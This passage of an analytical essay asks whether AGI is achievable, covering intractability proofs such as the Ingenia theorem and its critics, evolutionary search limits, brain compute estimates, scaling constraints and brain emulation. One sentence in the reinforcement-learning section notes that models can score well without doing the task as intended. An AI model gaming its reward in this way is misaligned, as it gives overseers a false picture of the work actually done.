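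Roli and colleagues acknowledge that observers may be unable to tell a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing. They answer that their account explains more about organisms, including how they maintain and repair themselves. This is a reason to believe that organisms are real agents, but it does not show that an imitation would perform any worse. If AGI means matching human performance, a good enough imitation would qualify.

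### A list of twenty-three requirements

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, July 2026) has a much longer list of things that artificial systems may lack. Writing from a law firm in New Delhi, Bakshi names twenty-three constraints, or structural properties that any general intelligence would need. He looks for them in AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and uses science fiction as a source of ideas but not of evidence. He started with thirty candidates and removed or merged those that failed his tests. Among other things, a constraint had to be necessary for any general intelligence and have support from at least two independent traditions.

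| Group | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | Representational granularity, attentional resource, causal reasoning, curiosity |
| Identity and continuity | Continuity of identity, self-model, semantic stability |
| Learning and knowledge | Narrative reasoning, error correction, layered learning, cultural transmission |
| Social systems | Social intelligence, structured disagreement |
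| Institutional systems | Institutional intelligence, interpretation, systemic coherence |
| Economics and evolution | Evolutionary dynamics, incentive compatibility |
| Human foundations | Embodiment, emotion and valuation, intrinsic goal formation |
| Environment and context | Symbol grounding, time horizon |

Symbol grounding means that a system's symbols connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols. Intrinsic goal formation means that the system generates its own goals, which is close to what Roli and colleagues require. Evolutionary dynamics is the idea that human cognition is robust because selection, rather than a designer, shaped it.

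Bakshi argues that these constraints belong to different levels of description and that none can be reduced to another. He concludes that neither a single design advance nor scaling alone can produce AGI. This does not follow, because two properties can require separate descriptions and still have a common cause. In biological evolution, for example, mutation and selection produced a species with grounded symbols, curiosity, social intelligence and eventually courts of law, without a separate breakthrough at each level of description.

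Bakshi is more cautious about the list itself. He examines only six of the constraints in depth and treats the other seventeen, including evolutionary dynamics, as candidates for further study. He also recognises that humans are the only available example of general intelligence, which makes it hard to separate what general intelligence requires from what humans happen to have. His test of necessity is meant to separate the two, but it cannot do so reliably from one example. The list is more useful as a set of abilities to check for than as evidence that engineers cannot produce them together.

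### Which barriers would more computation remove?

More computing power would help with some of these barriers much more than with others.

| Barrier | Would more computation remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A world that runs out of problems | Partly, by making larger and more detailed worlds possible | A way to keep generating new kinds of problem |
| A fitness function that saturates or has loopholes | No, since a faster search reaches the limit or the loophole sooner | Evolving opponents, or better measures of general ability |
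| A fixed encoding | Only if the encoding can itself evolve | Genes that control growth, or a learned source of mutations |
| Too few births or generations | Yes, if the population has not already reached one of the other limits | Higher mutation rates, up to a point |
| Parts without unforeseen uses | In principle, through more detailed physics, but full detail costs too much | Physical devices, or simpler physics with room for surprises |

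An experimenter can test whether a plateau comes from a shortage of computation by running the same system at several sizes. If progress continues further as the population grows from a thousand to a million to a billion, scale is at least part of the problem. If all three runs stop at the same place, something else is missing. POET's first version stopped because it lacked new kinds of terrain, while the bacteria in Lenski's experiment needed time to evolve the ability to eat citrate. Several barriers can also be present at once, so a system may stall again after one is removed.

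This weakens the argument from evolutionary algorithms even if computing power becomes plentiful. The argument was attractive mainly because rerunning evolution does not require anyone to understand intelligence. But a programmer who cannot copy nature in full has to decide which problems the world should contain, what selection should reward and how genes should describe a mind. Each of these decisions requires some understanding of intelligence.

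## Whether finding a mind is a computationally intractable problem

A programmer who understood intelligence well enough might choose the right world, rewards and encoding. But van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that no method of training a machine on human data can create a human-like mind. They offer a mathematical proof that the resources needed grow far too fast as situations become more complex.

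### How a search gets out of hand

Suppose a festival organiser has to choose which of n bands to invite, subject to conditions such as "invite the Larks, or invite the Owls, or leave out the Herons". Each band is either in or out, so there are 2^n possible line-ups. Checking one line-up is quick, but checking them all becomes impractical as n grows. The table compares this search with a method that takes n^3 steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

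| Bands (n) | Method that takes n^3 steps | Trying all 2^n line-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster would let the organiser consider only ten more bands in the same time, since 2^10 is about a thousand.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n^3. These problems form the class P. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions anyone can check in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. The organiser's problem, known as 3-SAT, is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

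Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm for NP-hard problems is impossible. If one existed, P and NP would be the same class, and a single algorithm could solve enormous sudokus, break today's encryption and automate the proofs of theorems, as Quanta Magazine (2023) explains. Most computer scientists think P and NP are different, so they treat NP-hard problems as intractable.

However, NP-hardness is about the worst cases. If each of the organiser's conditions mentions at most two bands, the problem becomes 2-SAT, which a computer can solve quickly even for thousands of bands. Engineers also solve many 3-SAT problems from industry with millions of variables, because those problems have a structure their programs can exploit. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) argues that AI and other advances in computing have already brought most of the benefits people hoped P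 = NP would bring, without breaking encryption. So an NP-hardness proof is a good reason to stop looking for a method that always works, but a weaker reason to give up on a particular case.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour b is also a string of bits. For every situation there is a set B_s of behaviours that a human might show, out of the set B of all possible behaviours. Ingenia can draw as many examples of situations and human behaviours as she likes from a distribution D. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

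Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random guess would do so. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. The margin ε(n) can shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia needs only a probability δ(n) of finding such a program, and δ(n) can be similarly small.

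Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and she knows that a suitable program exists. That program can also be quick to run, so the only difficulty is finding it. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers must face a harder problem than Ingenia does, so any lower bound on the resources she needs would also apply to them.

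The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone receives a size limit k and random n-bit inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. They are promised that either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must decide which is true. Although the two possibilities are very different, no tractable method can always tell them apart, on the usual assumptions about NP.

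Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Give M the labelled inputs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating inputs as situations and labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M many times and test each resulting program on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

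If M finds a good program in only 1 percent of its runs, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1 percent. If no good program exists, M cannot find one. The procedure therefore almost always gives the right answer, and it does so in polynomial time. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, M cannot exist.

### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like but differs from humans in exponentially many situations. They don't think engineers could avoid this by building separate abilities, such as language and reasoning, and joining them. If building and joining the parts were both tractable, building the whole system would be tractable too, which the theorem rules out.

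They dispute the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must have a tractable procedure that provably finds the target. This is a fair demand of anyone who promises success. But engineers may succeed without a guaranteed method, as they often do with 3-SAT, so AGI could be feasible without being inevitable.

The decoy argument is also hard to test. If a machine behaves unlike a human, that supports the theorem, and if it behaves like one, van Rooij and colleagues infer that the tests were not critical enough. Yet they set a very low standard and say that existing systems fail to meet it. A language model typically chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens and often picks the one a human writer used next, which is far better than chance. A defender could reply that written text is only part of human behaviour, or that the advantage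 would disappear in more complex situations, but the theorem is not evidence for either claim.

### What kind of data the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof uses D in two senses. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. A method that learned human behaviour might fail completely on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance, which would make step 2 uninformative. The theorem shows only that no tractable method learns every distribution of this kind, which computer scientists have known in broad terms since the 1980s.

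Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For example, human chess moves obey the rules of chess, and people rarely produce random strings of letters when they speak. Guerzhoy compares treating human behaviour as arbitrary to calling a particular set of conditions intractable because 3-SAT is NP-hard, without checking whether it is a case of 2-SAT.

Guerzhoy also points out that the proof uses no facts about humans. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to train image classifiers, would leave the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. Someone could reply that the networks succeeded at an intractable task by luck, so he gives a simpler example. The same reasoning would make it intractable to learn whether an image's average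 brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is easy.

This objection refutes the claim that van Rooij and colleagues have proved AGI intractable. Their best defence would be that human thought is general enough to make D nearly arbitrary. They describe general intelligence as the ability to use arbitrary beliefs to solve arbitrary new problems, and they note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. For example, if some people encrypt messages with secret keys, no tractable method could learn to predict what they write.

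Guerzhoy doubts that this would rescue the proof. People have limited working memory and may not be able to execute arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down the steps, the data may include those steps and become easier to learn from. If the data leave out a secret key, a human observer couldn't predict the encrypted messages either, so failing to predict them would not make a machine less intelligent than a person. AGI requires a machine to match what people can do, not to predict everything they will do.

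The limit on program length is another gap. The proof sets Ingenia's K equal to k, but the promise in Perfect-vs-Chance doesn't cover programs much longer than k. A far longer program might beat a coin toss even when no short one does, and if Ingenia could use it, step 4 would give the wrong answer. Hirahara's original theorem allows for somewhat longer programs, but not for arbitrarily long ones. The limit could matter in practice, because engineers usually train networks with far more weights than the task seems to need. In the 1980s Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant found a class of logical rules that is NP-hard to learn if the learner must express the answer in the rules' own compact form, but tractable if the answer can take a longer form.

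The theorem also does not establish the problem size at which the computation becomes impractical. Suppose a search takes 1.0001^n steps. This number grows exponentially, but it is less than three at n = 10,000 and about 3 × 10^43 at n = 1,000,000. To show that AGI is infeasible, someone would have to estimate n for real human situations and how much computation learning requires at that size.

### Inductive bias and no free lunch

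Examples alone cannot determine how a learner should answer cases it has not seen. Suppose inputs are strings of three bits and the answer is always 0 or 1. There are 8 inputs and 2^8 = 256 possible rules. After a learner has seen the answers for six inputs, four rules remain, one for each possible combination of answers for the other two inputs. If all four are equally likely, every method of guessing will be right half the time on average.

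This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method does better than any other on unseen cases when results are averaged over all possible problems. A method that does well on some kinds of problem must do badly on others. Its inductive bias, the set of preferences built into it, determines which kinds it does well on. If the answer has matched the first bit in all six examples, a learner that prefers simple rules will predict that it will match in the remaining cases too. This learner will do well in a world where simple rules are common.

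Image recognition shows how much this can help. There are about 10^3010 possible black-and-white images of 100 by 100 pixels, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. But almost all of these images look like random noise, whereas photographs of real things have a lot of structure. A convolutional neural network applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so once it has learned to recognise a cat's ear in one corner, it can recognise one in another. This design assumes that patterns useful in one part of an image will be useful in others, which is a very good assumption for photographs, though a poor one for arbitrary data.

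The no-free-lunch theorems are no argument against AGI, because AGI has to work only in our world. But they show that an engineer needs a suitable inductive bias, and more computing power does not automatically provide one. Humans got theirs from evolution. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find an inductive bias good enough for AGI. He does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, only that nobody has proved it intractable.

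Some of van Rooij's other work supports a more moderate reading of her theorem. *Theory Before the Test*, which she wrote with Giosuè Baggio, discusses an animal planning a route between feeding sites. The general problem is intractable, but it becomes tractable if the animal never has to consider more than five sites, or if every site has enough food. Van Rooij and Baggio say that intractability shows such a theory needs more constraints on its inputs or outputs, not necessarily that it is wholly misconceived. By the same standard, the Ingenia theorem would show that AI-by-Learning needs a more precise description of human behaviour.

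Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless repeated the stronger claim in June 2026, in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*. They treat the theorem as established and do not answer Guerzhoy's objection, although he made his reply public in 2024 and the journal that published the theorem also published the reply in 2026. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that even with astronomical resources technology companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, which is a more confident forecast than the theorem supports.

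### Does evolution face an intractable search?

The Ingenia theorem does not apply directly to evolution, which had no examples of human behaviour to learn from. But evolution also had to find brains among a vast number of possibilities, and several researchers have studied how hard such a search can be.

In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) start from the problem that always choosing the action with the best expected result is intractable, so real minds must do something else. One theory holds that minds make the best use of limited resources, another that they use a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, and a third that they consist of many specialised modules. All three assume that evolution has supplied a design that makes thinking tractable.

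Rich and colleagues treat the search for such a design as a computational problem and prove that it is intractable for all three theories. A toolbox of rules, for example, makes each decision easy, but choosing the rules is hard. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 rules out of 100, and a rule that works well in one toolbox may be useless in another. By their analysis, a mind that always calculated the best action would be tractable to evolve, but the calculations it needed to make each decision would be intractable.

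These results are also about worst cases. They show that no tractable process finds a good design for every possible set of situations, but our ancestors faced only one history of environments. Rich and colleagues acknowledge that we rarely know exactly how evolution proceeded. They conclude that "evolution did it" does not explain how thinking became tractable. A full explanation would also have to show what made the evolutionary search easier than the worst case.

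### When selection can find the answer

Leslie Valiant, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning, tried to describe which problems evolution can solve. His paper *Evolvability* (2009) models an organism that responds to different conditions, and whose fitness depends on how often its response matches an ideal one. Each generation tries a limited number of mutations and keeps one that improves the match, or a neutral one if none does. A class of ideal responses is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal from any starting point, with population sizes and numbers of generations that grow only polynomially.

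Some simple classes of rules, such as those that respond only when every item on a list is present, are evolvable when all conditions are equally common, but parity rules are not. Suppose 20 chemicals can occur in an organism's surroundings, and the organism should respond when an odd number of a particular 7 are present. If each chemical is present half the time, independently of the others, a parity rule based on any other set matches the ideal response exactly half the time, even if that set differs from the correct one by a single chemical. Selection therefore cannot favor an almost correct rule over a completely wrong one. An engineer with about thirty error-free examples can usually find the correct set by solving a system of simple equations.

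Valiant also proved that every class that is evolvable in his sense is learnable from examples in polynomial time. The reverse is false, because parity functions are learnable but not evolvable. The theorem is the closest mathematical result to the evolutionary argument's step from what evolution did to what engineers can do. But nobody has shown that the evolution of brains fits Valiant's model, which assumes a fixed ideal response for every condition. And a polynomial-time algorithm can still need far more computation than people could supply.

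### Long waits and unreachable peaks

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) ask how long a population takes to find a genetic sequence with a new function. They find that on many fitness landscapes the time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if selection guides the population over a broad region around the target.

A rough calculation shows why a random search may not find even a broad region of sequences where selection helps. DNA has four letters, so a random sequence matches a target at about a quarter of its positions. Suppose that selection begins to help once half the positions match, even if the other half are wrong. For a sequence of 100 letters, about 1 random sequence in 15 million matches that well. For 1,000 letters, a fairly ordinary length for a gene, it is about 1 in 10^64, so a random search would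 practically never find one.

The result assumes that the search starts far from its target and that selection doesn't guide it until it is much closer. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the expected time becomes polynomial if some process keeps supplying new starting sequences only a few changes away from the target. Gene duplication can do this by producing spare copies of a working gene, which can change while the original keeps working. Evolution then doesn't depend on an event with odds on the scale of 1 in 10^64, but each new function must be close to something that already exists.

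The source of mutations can make a similar difference. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* gives an example from Chaitin's model of programs that approximate Ω. With uniformly random mutations, the expected time grows exponentially, but if mutations favour patterns that short programs can produce, it grows only slightly faster than the square of the model's measure of progress. This preference works like an inductive bias, although engineers could only approximate it.

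Evolution may also respond to a hard search by changing what it searches for. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* proposes that useful proteins became harder to find as genes grew longer. When complex cells appeared, proteins stopped getting longer on average, and most of the additional DNA was used to control when genes are active.

Evolution can take a very long time even when every step is an improvement. A fitness landscape is like a map in which neighbouring points differ by one mutation and height represents fitness. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) asks whether a population can reach any peak in a reasonable time, whereas biologists have often worried that it will get stuck on a low one. He uses the NK model, in which each of N genes affects fitness in a way that depends on K other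 genes. When K is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. On a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on every landscape with K = 2.

His *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) extends the argument to landscapes with only one peak. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) explains that on some of these landscapes, a population that always takes the best available mutation cannot reach the peak in polynomial time. The shortest route might need only one change in each gene, but the population switches genes on and off repeatedly because each change alters which other changes are useful. If the number of steps doubled with every two additional genes, a landscape with 100 genes could take about 10^15 steps.

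These results also concern worst cases on a fixed landscape. According to the 2026 review, few general results connect the length of a path to how genes interact, so nobody knows how often real landscapes are this hard.

A mind might still evolve even if the population can never reach a fitness peak. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) points out that a population which cannot settle on a peak will keep evolving, so the hardest landscapes could produce open-ended evolution. The continuing gains of Lenski's bacteria would fit this. Human intelligence did not have to be the best possible design, and an engineer building AGI needs only a program that is good enough. However, slow, endless improvement may still take too long to reach that level.

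### Does evolution's success refute the proofs?

Evolution used finite resources to produce minds, so any proof that no physical process could do so must be wrong. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if producing organisms with human-level language is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or such organisms arose on Earth through an exponentially unlikely event. He would rather doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such an unlikely event.

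The dilemma is too strict, because intractability describes how the required computation grows as cases get larger. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor time spread across many machines, but this did not show that factoring is tractable. Likewise, evolution could have produced one species with human-level intelligence without an exponentially unlikely event, even if no tractable method produces minds for every possible world. Our world may have been an easier case than the worst one, or one small enough to solve with a planet's resources.

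Evolution's success is evidence against the stronger claim that finding even a human-sized mind always takes astronomical resources. But this evidence is much weaker if Earth was extraordinarily lucky, and our existence cannot rule that out.

A defender of the proofs could add that evolution was never set the problem of producing humans. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* concedes that evolution "does not strictly provide solutions". Shuffling a pack of cards always produces an order that had a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, but this does not make it easy to shuffle the pack into an order chosen in advance. Similarly, the fact that evolution arrived at human intelligence does not show that a search aimed at human intelligence would be tractable.

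This is a good reply to anyone who treats evolution as proof that the search is easy. But the comparison with cards goes too far, because a shuffled pack has no tendency towards any order, whereas selection repeatedly produced memory, learning and tool use in separate lineages. The argument also helps engineers as much as the sceptic, because they do not have to reproduce one exact human mind either, and any program that does the same work would be enough. Unlike evolution, engineers also start with working examples of intelligence, including brains they can study and a vast amount of text people have written.

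## Routes that do not repeat evolution, and their resource limits

An engineer who starts from a working brain can also measure how much energy it uses. The human brain uses about 20 watts, so running one for thirty years takes some 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly half the electricity an average American home uses in a year. Human-level intelligence can evidently run on very little energy, at least in living cells.

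### How much computing a brain does

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate the FLOPS needed to do what a brain does.

1. Count the work of the parts. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the contacts between neurons, and each passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOPS.
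2. Take a part whose job machines can already approximate, such as the visual cortex, and scale up to the whole brain.
3. Use the energy supply as a ceiling. At the Landauer limit, 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second, so the brain cannot be doing more FLOPS than that if each operation erases at least one bit.
4. Compare how fast brains and computers move information around.

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOPS is enough, and gives less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He calls these back-of-the-envelope figures and says neuroscientists have no consensus. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him tended to favor low estimates.

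The uncertainty makes a large practical difference. The table assumes chips that perform 10^15 FLOPS per kilowatt and electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| FLOPS needed | Chips | Power | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 1 | 1 kilowatt | $0.10 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 100 kilowatts | $10 |
| 10^21 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | $100,000 |

A machine that needed 10^17 FLOPS to do one person's thinking would still cost less to power than many people earn, but one that needed 10^21 FLOPS would require a large power station.

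The main difficulty, however, may be moving and storing data rather than arithmetic. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* used the fourth method and counted how many connections a machine can follow per second. By that measure, the brain was between about one and thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer of the time. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimated that simulating one mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons are similar, simulating 86 billion of them takes 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOPS, which requires at most a few hundred chips. It also takes 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, which requires 4,500 to 9,000 chips with 288 gigabytes each.

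### Cheap to run, expensive to find

None of these figures is an estimate of the computation needed to find the design, which can take far more than running it. In Carlsmith's example from machine learning, the image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a photograph, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times more. He adds that the right software for a brain-sized computer "may be very hard to create", and doesn't try to estimate how hard.

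The size of the human genome gives a rough idea of how much a search for general intelligence would have to find. The genome holds only about 750 megabytes, far too little to list an adult brain's connections. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. He noted that many animals are competent before they have had time to learn much. A foal stands within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Their genes must therefore supply useful wiring, but only through rules compact enough to fit in the genome.

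In 2024, Zador's group imitated this arrangement by training a small artificial network, standing in for the genome, to generate the weights of a much larger one. This method compressed several standard designs by orders of magnitude, and the large networks sometimes performed nearly as well "at birth" as fully trained ones. On the more complex problems, the compressed rules also made new tasks easier to learn.

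So an engineer doesn't have to specify 10^14 connections. A short set of rules for growing a network and letting it learn could be enough, as it is for a newborn. The rules may be much shorter than the human genome's 750 megabytes, because comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves only about a tenth of human DNA, and that tenth specifies the rest of the body as well as the brain.

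A short answer can still be very hard to find. A 256-bit encryption key fits into 32 bytes, but no computer could find it by trying every possibility. The genome also relies on a living cell to read it and on years of experience to fill in the details. I think the bottleneck is good evidence that the design is compact, but weak evidence that the search for it is short.

Language models are also built from a short specification. The code that defines a model and its training procedure is far shorter than a genome, but a trillion trained weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes. However, the genome builds a brain that learns from much less data. Children hear roughly 100 million words by early adolescence, while large models train on more than ten trillion.

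### Training on what minds have made

Text, code and pictures are products of evolved minds. A network that learns to predict them doesn't have to discover language or arithmetic through selection, because people have left many examples of both. This is why training can succeed with far less computation than evolution used. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, its largest estimate for any model released up to then. A human upbringing of thirty years takes about 10^24 FLOP on Carlsmith's central figure, so training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Epoch AI also estimated that the training cost about half a billion dollars and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, enough to run 59,000 brains for thirty years.

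Progress on this route follows a fairly regular pattern. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error falls with training computation C roughly as

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation lowers the error by about 11 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. A small gain in prediction can still matter a great deal, since predicting the last line of a proof can require following the argument. Sarma and colleagues count this relationship between computation and error among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have real predictive value. But nobody knows how low the error would have to fall for a model to reach general intelligence, or whether a lower error would be enough.

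Training computation has recently grown about fivefold a year. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest single training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. The last column shows when training runs would reach each limit if they grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, released in July 2025.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 (FLOP) | When the trend gets there |
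|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 | Early 2029 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 | Early 2030 |
| Data | 2 × 10^30 | Late 2030 |
| Delays between sequential steps | 3 × 10^31 | 2032 |

Each figure is the middle of a range that spans an order of magnitude or more. The limits can also rise after 2030 as companies build more power stations and chip factories. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute expected the largest training run of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Even 16 gigawatts is about half a percent of the world's average electricity use, so the limit is how fast people can build and how much they will pay. If the trend continues, the computing clusters of 2030 will cost more than $100 billion, according to another 2025 Epoch AI report.

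Text may run short sooner than the table suggests. By a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a model makes the best use of its computation with about 20 tokens of text per weight. Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, allowing for repeated use. That is enough for 15 trillion weights, and at six FLOP per weight per token the run would take

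6 × (15 × 10^12) × (300 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP

This is 54 times the figure for Grok 4, and the trend would reach it around the start of 2028. Epoch AI's figure for data is much higher because it also counts images, video and audio. In *Will scaling work?*, an older essay written as a debate, the sceptic claims that the data fall short by a factor of 100,000 and that self-play is too difficult to fill the gap. The believer replies that someone whose main objection is a lack of data has nearly conceded that the method works.

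Since then, companies have put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. This method needs little new text, but it works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Elsewhere, a model can score well without doing the task as intended, as with a fitness function that has loopholes.

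Power is the scarcest resource for this route over the next few years, and informative data probably matter more after that. The route would fail if human data contained too little evidence of some essential ability and nobody could write a reliable score for it. It would also fail if progress per FLOP were so slow that resources ran out before general intelligence was reached. Better methods reduce this second risk. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language modelling had halved about every eight months.

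### Dettmers and the hardware wall

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the limits are much closer. He is an expert on making neural networks run efficiently, and his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) rests on the physical side of computing. The argument has four steps:

1. A useful computation has to bring distant information together as well as process it. Smaller transistors make the processing cheaper, but help much less with moving data to and from memory.
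2. Steady progress in almost any field takes exponentially growing resources.
3. For years, better graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) paid for that growth. Their performance for the money peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that engineers can add only once.
4. Growth now has to come from spending, which leaves perhaps one or two years of scaling before further improvement becomes physically infeasible.

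The third step is partly right about lower precision, one of those features. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves their length three times, which makes computation eight times faster if each halving doubles the speed. Only two more halvings are possible before a number has a single bit. But in Epoch AI's data on AI chips, the price of a given level of performance is still falling by about 30 percent a year at fixed precision, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018.

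Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, published a reply a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he accepts that the constraints are real but points out that leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' capacity, and that models answering users often use less than 10 percent. He adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips came into use. Together AI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells computing services. Even perfect use of the chips would give at most a fivefold gain in training, equal to one year of growth at the recent rate.

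Dettmers and Fu appeared together in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Dettmers again stressed data movement and the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay that arises because most computers keep memory and processor apart. Fu argued that much performance was still unused.

Even if Dettmers is right about chips, the claim in his title doesn't follow. He never estimates how much computation AGI needs, so he cannot show that a limit on hardware growth puts it out of reach. He argues that human brains have also reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for a larger one. That limit applies to an animal that has to eat, and human-level intelligence is possible within it. He also praises small companies such as Moonshot AI for matching the leading models with few resources, which suggests that better software can replace some of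 the missing hardware.

Part of the disagreement is about the word. Dettmers says AGI should include physical work, and doubts that household robots would be worth their cost. A machine that did all of a person's cognitive work would not meet his definition. His forecast of one or two more years is easier to test, since it runs out at the end of 2027. (He has since said that an AI model produced over 95 percent of the essay's text, from ideas he dictated.)

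### Copying a brain

Brain emulation avoids the search for a design. Zanichelli and colleagues require an emulation to behave like the original, and for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would remember as much of the event as the writer does.

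The work has five main steps:

1. Record the activity of neurons in a living brain.
2. Preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them under a microscope.
3. Trace every neuron through the slices with AI, and have people correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a map of all the connections.
4. Give each neuron and synapse rules of behaviour, and adjust them until the model matches the recordings.
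5. Connect the model to a real or simulated body and test what it does.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All, first in 1986 | Crawling and simple responses to surroundings |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, with corrections under way | Single circuits, and swimming in response to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Some feeding and grooming responses |
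| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth | Feasibility tests with simplified neurons |

The sceptics' best example is the worm *C. elegans*, whose wiring has been known since 1986. In Schons, *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, critics ask how anyone can hope to emulate something larger when there is still no convincing digital worm. Part of the answer is that a wiring map doesn't show all the ways neurons affect each other. Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons in the worm's head and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Recordings of neural activity are incomplete too, as no team has yet recorded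 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once.

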